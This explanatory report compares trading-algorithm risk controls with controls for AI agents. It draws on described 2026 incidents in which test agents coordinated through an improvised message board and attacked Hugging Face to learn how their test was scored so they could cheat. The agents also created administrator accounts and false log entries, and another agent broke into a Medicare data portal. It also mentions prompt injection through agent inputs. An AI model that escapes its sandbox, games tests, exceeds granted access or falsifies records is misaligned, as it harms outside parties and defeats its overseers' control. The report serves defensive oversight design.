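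A slower mistake could get past every limit in the table. If one agent buys a €450 chair every morning, each order is below the soft block, the agent's daily total is about €850, and the throttle never counts more than one chair a day. The manager could catch this by comparing each branch with its own past spending. With an alert set at twice the usual €2,000 a week, she would find out on Friday, after the fifth chair.

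## Where the trading model fails for AI agents

The office manager gave her purchasing agents the same controls that firms use for trading algorithms, and the case for doing this rests on an analogy. Trading algorithms act too quickly for anyone to approve each step, yet firms mostly keep them under control with limits, alerts, stop commands and named supervisors. AI agents also act without anyone approving each step, so by this analogy the same controls should work for them.

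This conclusion follows only if agents resemble trading algorithms in the ways that make the controls work. A trading firm can measure the possible harm of an order before sending it, and every order leaves through a gateway the firm controls. The firm can trace each order to one algorithm and one person. Cancelling orders is quick and usually safe, exchanges run their own checks, and the algorithm doesn't work around its limits. None of these conditions holds completely, even in trading.

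### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures how well they can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

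OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release.

In the other incident, on 19 June Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

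### Measuring harm before an action

An order to buy 500 shares at €20 commits a firm to spending €10,000. Because orders have prices and quantities, a firm can compare them, add them up and set limits. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes writing these limits as mathematical rules, so that the gateway rejects any trade an agent cannot prove to be within them. This is feasible because the market access rule already describes much of the risk in numbers.

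Those numbers miss some kinds of harm. Merrill Lynch's Tyco order had the right quantity but went to the market too fast, and a manipulative strategy can consist entirely of orders within the limits. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on two Claude models in a simulated market. Automatic order checks eliminated every alert about improper trading, but all the alerts had concerned agents trading with themselves, which the checks block by design. The absence of alerts therefore did not show that the agents complied with the other rules. The checks also reduced one model's completed trading as a market maker by about 15%.

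The problem is much worse for agents that write emails or manage files, because their actions often have no common unit. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that a single malicious instruction slipped into an agent's input could trigger mass emails, deleted data or misused passwords. A company can't add these harms together. An email that reveals a planned takeover to one person may do more damage than a newsletter sent to 50,000 people by mistake.

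Narrow tools can make some of this work measurable. A company could give a customer service agent one tool that sends any of 20 approved letters and another that refunds up to €50, instead of an ordinary email account. A hundred refunds would then cost at most €5,000, and the worst letter the agent could send would be one that somebody had already approved. But a person would have to help customers whose problems fit none of the 20 letters.

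### One gateway for every action

An exchange accepts orders only under a member's identifying code, so the member has a point where it can block them. Even so, naked access once let some orders bypass the broker's checks, and Knight Capital ran its checks too early in the order's path to catch the unwanted orders.

An agent that can browse, send emails and run code has several ways to affect the outside world, and the code it runs may create more. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that the agents had no direct internet access. They reached it through an internal service that OpenAI had provided for their work. Some of their later actions took place on other companies' computers, where OpenAI had no gateway.

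The closest equivalent to an order gateway is a restricted network, which blocks every destination except the few an agent needs. The company has to protect each permitted service as carefully as the boundary, since that service may have wider access than the agent. OpenAI's planned repairs include two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that a fault in one does not open a way out. These restrictions suit an agent that fills in forms much better than one that does research, because a research agent limited to a fixed list of websites will miss relevant information elsewhere.

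Payments are easier to control. Whichever website an agent buys from, the money normally comes from the company's bank account or card, so a spending cap there covers every purchase.

### Tracing an action to an agent and a person

The European Commission says in the preamble to RTS 6 that a firm should always be able to tell which algorithms, traders or clients are responsible for an order. Firms sometimes fail at this, as Tanius Technology did when several employees traded under one ID. But the task is usually manageable because each order normally comes from one algorithm.

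Responsibility for an action can be spread over many agents. In METR's random sample of 30 agents from the July incident, nine had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. If one agent finds a password, a second shares it and a third uses it, the login record shows only the third.

Many of OpenAI's agents also shared a login for the internal service, so the login could not identify which of them had acted. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was behind it but did not even know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

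METR eventually traced most of the messages to particular agents. This took three people six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 worth of AI use, which OpenAI provided free. The records were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that took some time to find. About 7% of the records also contained false entries that the agents had created, although all the cases METR found were small tests.

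A company can make agents' actions easier to trace by giving each agent its own login, keeping the logs where agents can't change them, and recording who or what requested each action. It can also attach a person's name to every agent, as CME does with operator IDs, but the name doesn't show that the person was supervising the agent. OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and nobody could monitor even a few thousand by reading what they write.

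### Stopping agents

A trading firm can cancel its open orders almost at once, but it keeps any positions it holds and may leave a hedge half finished. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, recommends that once many agents trade the same share, an agent that breaches a limit should halt instead of selling its position, because if they all sold together they could cause the crash the limit was supposed to prevent.

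Stopping a single office agent can be as quick as stopping a trading algorithm, but it doesn't recall emails the agent has already sent. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some of them in neither. Any accounts it has created or programs it has started on other systems may remain active after it stops.

OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests on 20 July and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. A trading firm using a kill switch can get a list of its open orders from the exchange, but OpenAI first had to find out what it needed to stop. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI was also cleaning up after an intrusion.

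The best solution is to make actions reversible for a while. Suppose a company holds every email from an agent for ten minutes before sending it. If the agent writes 30 emails an hour, about five are waiting at any moment, and a stop command can delete them. Backups and refundable bookings offer similar protection. But the delay helps little if nobody notices a fault for hours, because most of the emails will already have been sent.

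OpenAI is also developing a tool that can halt tests by type of work, agent or task, much as RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel some orders and leave others in place. The company is working on a way to end a test automatically if staff don't respond to an urgent alert.

### Outside checks and cancelled trades

Exchanges provide a second set of limits and can suspend a member whose algorithm causes problems. They also sometimes cancel completed trades, which greatly reduced Goldman Sachs's loss in 2013 but did little to reduce Knight's. In RTS 7, the European Commission requires venues to be able to cancel or revoke transactions when the venues' own systems malfunction. That requirement would not help a firm whose own algorithm was at fault.

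An agent on the open internet deals with organisations that have no such role and may not know it is an agent, though some will still catch it. Hugging Face detected the July attack and locked the agents out on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The Medicare case went less well. OpenAI's warning went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before Services Australia's staff saw it in a daily check. They confirmed the weakness four days later.

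Companies can partly replace the exchange by sending agents through intermediaries that already have controls. A card issuer can refuse or reverse a payment, and an online marketplace may refund a mistaken purchase. Agents could also identify themselves and give a phone number that someone answers at any hour, as the staff who monitor trading must. But no intermediary can recall a confidential document once strangers have copied it.

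### Agents that work around their limits

Knight's router did a great deal of damage without searching for a way around a control. Human traders may do this, for example by splitting an order to avoid a hard block.

Software can also find such gaps if its designers reward it for doing so. Nandi and colleagues used two fairly simple search methods to look for trading patterns that their simulator's conduct rules would miss, and both found some. When they asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to do the same, it refused in all 240 rounds. An AI agent may therefore be safer in this respect than a simpler program that only pursues a score, although this result comes from one model and one prompt.

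Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). A company therefore can't rely on harmless goals to prevent attacks, because an agent may attack simply by persisting with an ordinary task.

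Communication between agents makes this more dangerous. A limit on each agent works best if agents fail separately, so that one fault causes one small loss. In the July incident, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, another repeated it and shared the result, and hundreds then changed what they were doing. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the main message board joined the attack.

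OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved, though these made up only 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they worked. These patterns suggest that a company can reduce the pressure on an agent to get around its limits by letting it report that a task is impossible and by ending long sessions. The company should still keep those limits outside the agent, in more than one layer, in case the agent tries to get around them anyway.

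The July tests were an extreme case. OpenAI says the agents' tendency to break into other systems can fall more than 100-fold with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. That is the company's own measurement, and a rare problem can still matter in a large fleet. Suppose 1% of agents would try to get around a limit under test conditions. A 100-fold reduction leaves one in 10,000, or three agents in a fleet of 30,000. If those three can tell the others what they find, more agents may get around the limit.

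### Whether slower agents are easier to supervise

Some of these comparisons may understate how hard trading is to supervise, because trading algorithms can act so quickly. At the speed of Knight's router, even a prompt alert can come too late to prevent serious losses. An agent that works for hours should give people more time to intervene. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measured one AI trading system that took more than four minutes to reach a decision. A person who needs 65 seconds to receive an alert and stop the system could act well before its next trade.

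People also had time to intervene with the July agents, since more than two days passed between the first message on the agents' main board and the break-in at Hugging Face. But extra time helps only if somebody notices the problem and acts on it.

| Case | How long it took |
|---|---|
| RTS 6 standard | Alert within 5 seconds |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | Alerts within 6 seconds; the trader cancelled after nearly 14 minutes |
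| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 9 days from the break-in until OpenAI connected it with its agents |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Up to 54 days until OpenAI recorded it |

Fifty-four days is more than 900,000 times as long as five seconds, but that ratio overstates the difference because the five-second rule covers only events that a firm's alerts recognise. Citigroup took four months to notice that a fault had switched off one of its own checks. Still, the Medicare case shows that harm from an agent can happen quickly. The agent got into the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m., and OpenAI took weeks to find out.

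OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later. As at Citigroup, the alert arrived in time but did not lead anyone to stop the activity.

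Agents that work slowly can still do too much for people to follow. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from roughly a weekend of activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Over 48 hours, that is about six a minute, far slower than Knight's 1,500 trades a second. But if a person needed two minutes to check each event, keeping up would take 12 people on duty at all hours.

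OpenAI's new procedure makes better use of the time available. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. Half an hour would be far too long for the runaway algorithm in the earlier example, which would send 360,000 orders in that time, but it could be reasonable for an agent that drafts documents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but an alert is easier to design for an incident that has already happened.

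### Agent work that suits trading controls

Trading controls work best for agents whose actions can be priced or counted, pass through one channel and can be reversed. AI trading agents are an example. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated 400 of them and found that hard limits, combined with a faster way of responding, removed the crashes that the agents had caused or made worse. This held for all three AI models tested, though a real market may behave differently.

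Other kinds of work vary widely.

| Agent's work | Fit | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Buying supplies or paying invoices | Good | Spending cap at the bank; approved suppliers |
| Refunds and standard letters | Good | Limit per customer; fixed wording |
| Updating records | Good, with backups | Cap on the number of records changed in an hour |
| Writing code for later review | Fair | Isolated computer; a person approves the release |
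| Writing to outsiders in its own words | Poor | Approval or a delay before sending |
| Browsing freely and running code | Poor | Restricted network; short sessions |

The trading model partly fits coding agents. If an agent can only propose changes to a company's software, the approval step is a gateway, and the company can restore the previous version if something breaks. But the earlier experiments found that reviewers often miss faults in agents' code. The agent may also run programs while it works, before any review, so it also needs an isolated computer.

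Companies can sometimes split a job so that more of it fits the trading model. For example, one agent could search the web for a cheaper printer but be unable to buy anything. A second could place orders with approved suppliers but have no web access. The first should pass on only a product number and a quantity, because a free-text note could carry a malicious instruction from a website to the agent that spends the money.
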